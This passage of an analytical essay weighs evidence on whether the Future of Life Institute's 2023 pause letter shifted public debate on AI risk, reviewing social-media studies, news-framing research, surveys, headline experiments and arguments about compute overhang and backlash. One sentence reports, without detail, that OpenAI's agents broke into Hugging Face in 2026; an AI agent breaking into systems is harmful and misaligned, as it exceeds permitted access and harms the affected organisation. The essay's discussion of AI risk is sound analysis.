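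The retweet explanation is probably safer, because the diagrams are a less direct record of the day. They leave out accounts with fewer than ten connections and keep each interaction visible for several days, so the diagram for 28 March also includes older tweets.

The sample was also poorly suited to measuring the letter's effect. Jess and Bayhan wanted knowledgeable users, so they searched for "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT" combined with "generative", "LLM" or "large language models". A post saying "AI labs must stop before it's too late" would not have matched. Even Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, never had more than 19 interactions at a time in this network. People already using the term "LLM" in March 2023 had probably also heard the arguments about AI risk, so a newspaper story was unlikely to change how they talked.

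The network could change quickly without the letter's influence. Between 23 and 25 March, conversations involving Sam Altman spread to most of the accounts. Jess and Bayhan judged this to be unrelated to the letter because it was not yet public. They were less careful in suggesting that the letter's publication on the 22nd might explain a small cluster of negative tweets on 23 March, since hardly anyone had seen it by then.

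The paper's main purpose was to demonstrate a method, with the letter as an example. Its introduction says the letter played a "pivotal role" in alerting the public, but none of the paper's measurements support this.

### A peak in tweets about education

*ChatGPT in education* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found a much stronger reaction on the same date. The study covered 247,484 tweets from December 2022 to the end of March 2023 that contained "ChatGPT" and one of fourteen terms such as "school" or "homework". A language model trained on tweets classified 20% as negative, 52% as neutral and 28% as positive. The largest negative peak, which the study linked to the letter, came on 28 March. It was higher than the peaks in January, when schools banned ChatGPT and newspapers reported that it had passed business and law exams.

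One likely reason tweets about education changed in response to a letter about giant AI experiments is that the search terms included "learning", which also picks up "machine learning". Li and colleagues found tweets about AI in general among their results. They excluded these when they grouped the tweets by topic, but not when they measured sentiment.

The two Twitter studies can both be right. Suppose people post 100 tweets on an ordinary day, 20 of them negative. If they post 300 on the day of a big story, with the same proportions of negative, neutral and positive tweets, the number of negative tweets triples but the average sentiment stays the same. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether the peak they report is in the number or the share of negative tweets. If it is in the number, a surge in volume could have produced both results.

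The programs also score the same text differently. Jess and Bayhan give the example of a tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which TextBlob scored as almost neutral (0.047) and VADER as strongly negative (−0.681). Neither score shows what the writer was unhappy about. "This letter is a stupid publicity stunt" and "these chatbots are a menace" are both negative, but only the second writer might have signed the letter.

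Li and colleagues can't show whether the mood lasted, because their data end three days after the peak. Nor did people in their sample turn to the subject of extinction. The concern that grew when technology leaders called for a pause was about the limits of ChatGPT, such as its habit of inventing facts and sources. (They date this shift to April, after their data end, so they probably meant late March.)

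### News before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it. They gathered 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. A program labelled the sentences about AI with "frames", types of situation that particular words bring to mind. For example, "warn" and "warning" bring to mind the Warning frame, in which a speaker warns somebody about something.

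The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. The Warning frame became roughly three times as common relative to other frames. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people read 400 sentences containing such frames, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

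Much of this increase came from worries that had little to do with the letter, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Ryazanov and colleagues' example of a Warning frame is a headline about artists warning against AI-generated images. But mentions of broad or unspecified threats from AI, which are closer to FLI's concerns, also rose from about 15% of the sentences to about 30%.

The choice of dividing line makes it impossible to tell how much the letter contributed. Of the 182 days after ChatGPT's release, 118 had already passed by 28 March. Suppose that the Warning frame became three times as common in December and then stayed level. In that case the letter had no effect on it. Now suppose that the frame stayed at its old level until 28 March and then jumped to 6.7 times that level. With an even flow of articles, the average for the whole period would be

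(118 × 1 + 64 × 6.7) ÷ 182 ≈ 3.

Ryazanov and colleagues would have found the same tripling in both cases. Even in the second case, the letter would have been only partly responsible, along with Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, which fell within the same 64 days.

The researchers also do not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the changes. But they recorded each article's publication date, so someone could divide the articles again into those published before and after 28 March or, better, count the warnings each week.

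More warnings about AI do not necessarily lead to more articles about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the harms mentioned in news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a later study of six countries by the same researchers, found that socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage. In the United States, left-leaning outlets reported most on those risks, and right-leaning outlets on malicious uses of AI.

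These findings seem to contradict Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which describes the media of June 2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". Both could be true, since a few months of such coverage would be only a small part of the 34 months that Allaham and colleagues studied. An idea can also be well inside the Overton window without appearing often in the news.

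### Opinion articles in Sweden

Opinion articles give a better idea than counts of news articles of who is willing to argue that AI might end humanity. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion articles in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 made an argument about short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, and 11 about long-term risks (hypothetical or existential). The other 32 had no central argument about risk.

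The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles on short-term risk increased the most, and those on long-term risk only modestly. None of the 14 articles by politicians or the 10 by non-governmental organisations was about long-term risk. Academics alone wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four. These figures give little sign that the pause letter made extinction a respectable subject in Sweden, where an effect seemed likely because Max Tegmark is Swedish and the national media sometimes call on him as an expert.

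This is evidence against a strong version of Tegmark's claim, since the Overton window is mainly about what politicians can say. The evidence is not decisive, because 14 articles in more than two decades is a small sample. Politicians might also have become comfortable answering questions about extinction without wanting to write articles about it.

The dates of some articles are a bigger problem for the claim. Bruinsma and colleagues illustrate long-term risk with a Göteborgs-Posten article from 18 February 2023 that accuses leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the newspaper printed an article whose title means "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". (One of the researchers had co-written it, so a colleague classified it.) Swedish readers could therefore follow a dispute about extinction and present harms more than a month before the letter.

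Something similar had happened in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues write that much media attention has turned to long-term risk since the letter, citing New York Times articles by Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari as examples. According to their footnotes, Klein's article came out on 12 March and Harari's on 24 March. Harari may already have signed the letter, so his article may not be independent of the campaign. But neither writer was responding to the public reaction to the letter, which had not yet begun.

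### Counts by month, week and year

Finer time scales help most when they show what was happening just before the letter. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) contains monthly counts of headlines about ChatGPT and AI. There were 748 in December 2022 and 2,716 in February, so the number was nearly doubling each month. At the same rate of growth, March would have had

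2,716 × √(2,716 ÷ 748) ≈ 5,200

headlines even if FLI had published nothing. A record number of headlines in March is therefore no evidence for the letter unless it was well above that figure. GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard also came out that month, and either could have pushed the number higher.

Other measures of attention rose early too. Ryazanov and colleagues show that Google searches for AI surged immediately after ChatGPT's release. According to *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023), more people began tweeting about AI then, but the tone of their tweets did not change abruptly or show a long-term trend on any subject except cryptocurrency.

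*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks Reddit posts about OpenAI week by week. The share that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, or about 0.12 percentage points a week. At that rate, it would have risen only about two points between ChatGPT's release and the letter, and most of the remaining 17 points would have come long afterwards. But a straight trend line can hide a jump in a single week, and the paper tests for jumps only when companies released new models. The researchers could easily run the same test on the week of the letter, though a rise in negative posts might only mean that people were annoyed with ChatGPT.

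*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of companies' annual reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025. The doubling in 2023 is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because most of that year's reports covered financial years that had ended in 2022, and companies had probably finished many of them before 28 March. The much larger rise came later, when the letter was no longer news.

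The best available test would be a daily count, from January to June 2023, of news articles that mention both AI and human extinction. The most informative period would be 29 March to 30 April, after the letter became widely known and before Hinton's resignation. If the count jumped at the start of that period and stayed high, GPT-4's release would be a less convincing explanation, because it came two weeks earlier.

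Even a daily count could not fully separate the letter's effect from the effects of other events. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time appeared on 29 March, though any effect it had would partly be an indirect effect of the letter. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, two days later, was a separate event.

### A survey question from before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, surveyed Americans online in December 2022 and April 2023. Both times, it asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 6.9% to 12.3%. The organisation calls this growth of 178%, but the increase was 78%, because the later figure is 178% of the earlier one.

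In April, 350 people took part. If the December sample was the same size, the 5.4-percentage-point rise has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The rise was probably real, but the Observatory suggested that media coverage of ChatGPT caused it, and at least 80% of participants in each April survey had heard of the chatbot. Nearly nine in ten did not name AI, even though the letter had been in the news only weeks earlier.

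The same survey offers some evidence that the letter could change minds. Each participant answered questions, read or watched one news item, and then answered again. One item was a CNN interview in which Stuart Russell explained why AI experiments had to be paused, and another was a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus about the six-month pause. Average concern about AI rose by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale after the Russell interview and by 1.3 points after the Marcus interview.

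So coverage of the letter could worry people who paid attention to it, at least for a few minutes. The Observatory did not test whether the worry lasted, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. An item from The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue", raised concern as much as Russell's interview did, so the call for a pause was not essential to the effect.

Polls about a pause are less useful for measuring change, since pollsters had little reason to ask about one before FLI proposed it.

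### How to measure the Overton window directly

Nearly all of these studies measure how much people said about AI's dangers, or in what tone, but not whether others took those dangers seriously. When Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it a centre for "Terminator studies", according to a University of Nottingham blog post on the British press. A count of articles would include this coverage as attention to existential risk, even though the newspapers were making fun of it.

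A direct measure would start with a list of people chosen without regard to what they said later, such as every member of a parliament or everyone who presented a paper at a large AI conference in 2022. Researchers would then look for the date each person first said publicly that AI might cause extinction or that its development should stop.

Lists of people who spoke out, compiled afterwards, cannot replace studies of news and social media. By mid-June 2023, Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, could name scientists, heads of AI companies, a US congressman and a former president of Estonia who had warned of catastrophe or signed a statement about it. The list is broad, but two people on it, Altman and Hinton, had spoken about the danger before the letter was widely known. It also leaves out everyone who kept quiet.

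The researchers would also need to know people's private opinions, because Tegmark's claim is about those who were already worried. If anonymous surveys showed that private worry stayed about the same in the spring of 2023 while public warnings multiplied, he would probably be right that something had made it easier to speak. If private worry rose just as fast, people had changed their minds, as Hinton did, and progress in AI would be the better explanation.

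The personal risk of speaking out is harder to measure. A study could record whether journalists and officials mocked each public warning, argued with it or took it for granted. The White House press secretary's laughter in March and her serious answer in May are two such observations, but a study would need hundreds, many of them from before the letter. Researchers might lose a grant or job for speaking out. Those who stayed silent to avoid that left no text for a program to count, so interviews would be necessary.

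A change in the AI debate in spring 2023 could still have several causes, but comparing countries might help separate them. If politicians began to talk about extinction in April in countries where newspapers had covered the letter heavily, but not where newspapers had ignored it, GPT-4 would be a weaker explanation, because it came out in both groups of countries at the same time. But newspapers probably covered the letter most where people were already interested in AI, so researchers would also have to check that politicians in both groups had talked about AI in similar ways before March.

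## The case that the letter was counterproductive

Some critics of the pause letter say it achieved nothing, and others say it did harm. These criticisms conflict, because a letter that changed nobody's behaviour can't have sped up a race or used up regulators' time. If it did either, it had influence, which makes FLI's claims about hearings and laws more plausible.

Critics can argue, up to a point, that the letter was both ineffective and counterproductive, because a letter can fail to stop any training runs and still annoy the people running them. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as the story broke, makes both complaints. It dismisses the pause as a "feel-good" measure and calls broad moratoriums "ultimately counterproductive". These complaints are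 consistent if the letter's main harm was wasted attention. But claims that the letter did harm have to meet the same standard of evidence as claims that it succeeded, and in both cases ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have caused the effects attributed to the letter.

### Lost credibility with developers

Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI told Axios in autumn 2023 that FLI had undermined its credibility with AI developers, whose help it would need. He accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" and of claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. "It hurts the cause," he said. His argument is plausible, since engineers who feel accused of recklessness may refuse to work with their accusers.

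Hoffman had a commercial interest in rejecting a pause, but he was also one of the developers whose opinion was at issue, so his irritation is a small piece of evidence. Others in the industry were dismissive from the start. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained to Axios that the moratorium contained "no literal proposals", although people who had worked on the problem for a decade had signed it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng tweeted that only governments could stop every team, and that having them do so would be "awful innovation policy". Both men criticised the proposal, but neither said that he had stopped trusting FLI.

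The best reply is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement two months later, so the pause letter had not made them unwilling to express concern about AI publicly. But a different organisation ran that statement and did not ask for any particular policy, so FLI itself could still have lost standing while its cause gained supporters.

Hoffman also assumed that the cause depends on developers' goodwill. By September 2023 FLI was addressing its policy demands to governments, which can regulate companies without their goodwill. A survey of AI researchers' opinions of FLI from before and after March 2023 would show whether the damage was real. Without one, the main evidence for the charge is the testimony of people who already disliked the proposal.

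### Free advertising for the companies

Narayanan and Kapoor accused FLI of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it attacks. In the letter, FLI had cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 for the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". GPT-4's results on law and medical exams had attracted much hype at its launch, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that tests designed for people are a poor measure of how useful a model is in real work. They argued that FLI, by taking OpenAI's claims at face value, helped portray AI companies as "creators of otherworldly tools".

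Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that the letter was "dripping with #AIHype". In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna extended the complaint to later warnings and called for research into real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

If the letter worked as advertising, it should have brought the companies customers or investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the paper found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused this, and considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Anyone curious about OpenAI's technology in March 2023 could already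 try ChatGPT. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so the paper is not a neutral source, though its point about ChatGPT does not depend on who makes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the companies would also gain an excuse for secrecy. If people fear that criminals will use AI to mass-produce propaganda, a company can present keeping its model closed as a public service. OpenAI had given this as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the hype in the letter to lead companies to lock their models down further, making it harder for academics to help fix security flaws. OpenAI made its decision about GPT-4 before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. Meta then moved in the other direction that July by letting people download Llama 2.

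The charge is stronger as a complaint about the letter's accuracy than as a claim about its effects. Even on accuracy, later events have supported FLI more than its critics expected. FLI's worries about losing control of AI look less like science fiction since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though this does not show that FLI described GPT-4 accurately.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

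Critics most often argue that fear of a future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources. Narayanan went further in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, saying that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" long-term concerns to divert attention from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* reports that *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in a June 2023 editorial.

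Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument from articles like these. In their version it has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that may exist one day.
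2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

On investment, they object that more money for AI could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. On the second effect, they accept that executives are prominent, but point out that executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where those executives usually played risks down. Wealth and power explain executives' prominence without any talk of extinction. They agree that arguing for self-regulation could distract from present harms, but think a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating now.

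They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks, which looks like an attempt to suppress discussion of harm in general. Talking up extinction would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since it might frighten politicians into regulating more.

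Among politicians, they cite Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order likewise covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They reject the second premise because attention is not always fixed, but concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing about a model that escapes control.

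The paper concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered, but the paper's version of the argument is easier to refute than it needs to be. Its first premise combines four effects, so disproving any one of them makes the premise false, even though a critic needs only one effect that really does distract. Newsom's veto is also awkward evidence, because legislators had already spent time debating and passing the bill. The paper grants that the British summit emphasized existential risk and compares this to climate summits that put global warming ahead of habitat loss, which will not reassure someone who thinks the summit chose the wrong priority.

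The argument also concerns talk of existential risk in general, of which the pause letter was a small part. FLI listed propaganda and job losses among its concerns, but critics disliked how it framed them.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested whether people are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

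The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks, and one on its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

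Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. "Capability" meant whether AI would cause or be able to cause an outcome, "likelihood" whether it would happen within ten years, and "impact" how much it would matter if it did. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

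| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
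| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and more likely to do so.

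The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop fits the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect there probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop of 0.42 points is unlikely among the people in that study.

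Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as mixed and report no "consistent evidence" of distraction. That is a weaker claim than their article's title, which says the narratives "do not distract". Their experiments tested reworded news headlines in 2024, not the pause letter, so they can't show how the letter affected readers a year earlier.

### Budgets and staff time

The experiments don't reproduce the scarcity that worries critics. A participant can rate extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten each without having to prioritize one over the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but the results in their article come from the separate ratings.

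Institutions have to choose which problems to work on. If a regulator has 20 inspectors and moves five of them to testing the most advanced models, 15 remain for everything else unless it gets funding for more. A foundation with a fixed budget and a parliamentary committee with limited time face the same constraint. The regulator could do less about discrimination even as all 20 inspectors become more worried about it.

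According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The warning shows that the worry about distraction had reached Parliament and that talk of extinction had not persuaded everyone there.

To show that the letter distracted institutions, a critic would have to say where the money or time would otherwise have gone. For example, the £100 million for Britain's taskforce on foundation models ended up paying for research on extreme risks, but the government had originally intended the taskforce to give Britain its own AI capability. The research may therefore have displaced a British language model rather than a programme on bias.

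Swoboda and colleagues answer that funding for AI ethics groups continued and public interest in their subjects held steady or grew. They rely on the study by Grunewald that Häggström also cites. This evidence rules out a collapse in funding or interest, but almost every AI cause should have gained money and attention after ChatGPT, and ethics groups might have gained more without the competition. Grant records and staff assignments from before and after March 2023 would be better evidence than either side has produced, though even with them it would be hard to separate the effects of the pause letter from those of the extinction statement.

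### Whether the letter sped up the race

Gizmodo compared the supposed pause to a "firing gun", which suggests that the letter made AI companies move faster, but the article reports only that they moved faster afterwards.

A letter could in principle speed up a race, for instance by persuading a rival that the leader is close to something enormously valuable. Gary Marcus made a claim of this kind in 2026 about people who warn of imminent human-level AI. Elon Musk signed the letter and started xAI within four months, but he had been talking about powerful AI for years and did not need FLI to persuade him that it might be worth building.

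The timing also weakens the claim that the letter accelerated AI development. Microsoft's chief executive had announced a race, and Google had declared its "Code Red", before the letter appeared. To blame the letter for any of the later acceleration, a critic would need evidence that an investor or executive cited it as a reason to hurry.

### Whether a pause would have backfired

A separate argument is that a pause would have made AI more dangerous. The companies did not pause, so the letter can't have caused that harm. At most it raised the chance of a harmful policy, and that chance seems to have been small.

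The fullest discussion took place in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised it. Everyone involved thought that AI was dangerous, according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Yet the organisers found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Alexander called the letter a "watered-down compromise" between other positions, and said people had signed it to support one or another of those.

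One alternative that participants preferred was to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study, and to end it before a rival country caught up. If China were two years behind, the pause would last slightly less than two years. David Manheim wanted a pause that would last until governments had a regulator to inspect the most advanced models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration inspects medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop.

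Alexander's description is a little unfair to FLI, which had also asked for regulators, audits and, if the companies refused, a government moratorium. That puts the letter closer to Manheim's position than to a request for only a six-month pause. But FLI based its starting date on the release of GPT-4 rather than on any measure of danger, so the objection about timing still holds.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against any pause for three main reasons: safety researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, development would move underground or to countries with looser rules, and AI might improve dangerously fast when the pause ended.

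The last of these is the argument from compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during a pause in training, so companies could use several years of improvements at once when the pause ended. That jump would deprive people of the time that gradual progress gives them to find and fix problems in each new system. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty.

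Those are long pauses. At the same rate, six months would give

2^(0.5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.15,

or 15% more computing power for the money. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a forum post about this debate, made much bolder assumptions for a three-year pause. He or she multiplied a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from better algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending, for a total of about 32,000. Even at that pace, six months would give a factor of only 5.7. Gemini Ultra used about 2.4 times as much computation as GPT-4 when Google announced it that December, so steps of a few times were already normal in the industry. Overhang is a serious objection to a ban of many years and a weak one to the pause that FLI proposed.

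Another objection Alexander reports further undermines this argument. Most people in the debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If so, FLI's pause would not have delayed any progress, so none would have been stored up for later.

### Whether overhang happens at all

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical cases of overhang. To count, a technology had to show steady growth, a halt imposed from outside, and then a rapid return to the old trend because its inputs had improved during the halt.

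It found no good match. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, and when people put them in cars in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years. But it did not quite return to its old trend, and then it stalled again. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but technical difficulties caused that pause, not a ban.

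The article suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. A ban discourages investors and students, who may not come back. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so chips would improve more slowly if those companies stopped training. Temporary bans also tend to leave permanent rules behind. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year replaced the suspension with strict guidelines, some of which still apply.

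A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. Others pointed out in the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk* that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and that people would keep using existing models during a pause, so demand for chips would fall by less than the article assumes.

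AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, argues that a limit on training causes a later jump only if governments suddenly lift it (or companies evade it) and developers can then catch up to where they would have been. He doubted that they could catch up completely, because a company learns from each training run how to do a larger one.

The first condition creates a problem for both sides. If temporary bans usually become permanent, a sudden jump is unlikely. That is the best answer to the overhang argument, but it also makes the fears of Matthew Barnett, another participant, more reasonable. He opposed most kinds of pause because he feared that one might never end, or that sustaining it would take increasingly harsh international pressure. Stein-Perlman advised deciding in advance what follows a limit, such as safety tests for each training run or a ceiling that rises gradually.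 FLI's protocols were meant to settle this, though it is doubtful that anyone could have written and agreed on them in six months.

The other standard objection is that a pause would put whoever obeyed it at a disadvantage. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to an industry-funded think tank, warned on the first day against "allowing China to gain an advantage". The same problem arises between companies, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to stop. FLI had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", so a pause by careful companies alone would not have met its demand. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* similarly objected that Belrose was criticizing a temporary pause in a few countries, whereas supporters wanted a stopgap on the way to international rules. But Belrose had deliberately discussed the policy that governments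 would probably adopt rather than the ideal one, and people who write an open letter can't control which version governments adopt.

### Political backlash

Zvi Mowshowitz charges that the letter gave opponents a "club", in the sense that they can use it to establish guilt by association. A politician who wants to defeat a modest rule on testing can say that the rule's supporters really want to shut the industry down, and point to a famous letter that asked for something close to that.

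American and British politics turned against talk of AI safety in 2025, starting with Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order. "Pacing the Frontier," which employees published in 2026, did not ask for a pause.

These events are what a backlash would look like, but each has more obvious causes. Trump reversed many of Biden's policies, and competition with China and hopes of economic growth would have pushed governments the same way even without the letter. A change that came nearly two years after the letter is also hard to attribute to it.

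Events in 2023 are more informative, because the letter was still recent. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley knew about the proposed moratorium, and Blumenthal argued against it, but they went on to propose licences for advanced AI. The members of the European Parliament who called parts of the letter "alarmist" promised stricter rules in the same document. If the letter's extremism had discredited milder regulation, these politicians should have been among the first to back away from such regulation. The call to stop altogether may even have made their proposals look moderate.

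Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed FLI's 2025 statement, which is also evidence against a backlash along party lines. A politician citing the pause letter as a reason to oppose a particular rule would be much better evidence for Mowshowitz's claim. He may still be right about the "club" as a debating tactic, since a tactic can be common without deciding any votes.

### False alarms

The last charge is that FLI raised a false alarm, since companies went on to train models well beyond GPT-4 and humanity has survived. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* had warned that if the training runs turned out to be harmless, "the AI safety group loses credibility".

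People do fear this kind of blame. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, who were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected that if nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and hold them responsible for wasting society's resources. The studies measure people's expectations about giving warnings, so they do not show that FLI or its signatories were judged this way. The findings fit Max Tegmark's account of why worried researchers had kept quiet, and a letter with thousands of signatories would leave each of them with little of the blame.

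The charge also rests on a misreading of the letter. FLI asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and wanted companies to wait until they could show that their systems were safe. It did not predict a catastrophe within six months or from the next model, so the absence of one does not show that its call for caution was wrong.

The essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* makes the general point that when someone correctly warns of an unlikely event, the event usually doesn't happen. If someone warns of five unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 10%, the chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That person will probably look like a crank despite having judged every risk correctly.

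The author admits on the blog world spirit sock puppet, where the essay also appeared, that this reasoning could excuse any number of bad warnings too. The proposed remedy is to score many predictions by the same person or movement together. About one in ten of the events that someone gave a 10% chance should have happened. FLI gave neither a probability nor a date in the pause letter, so nobody can score it this way.
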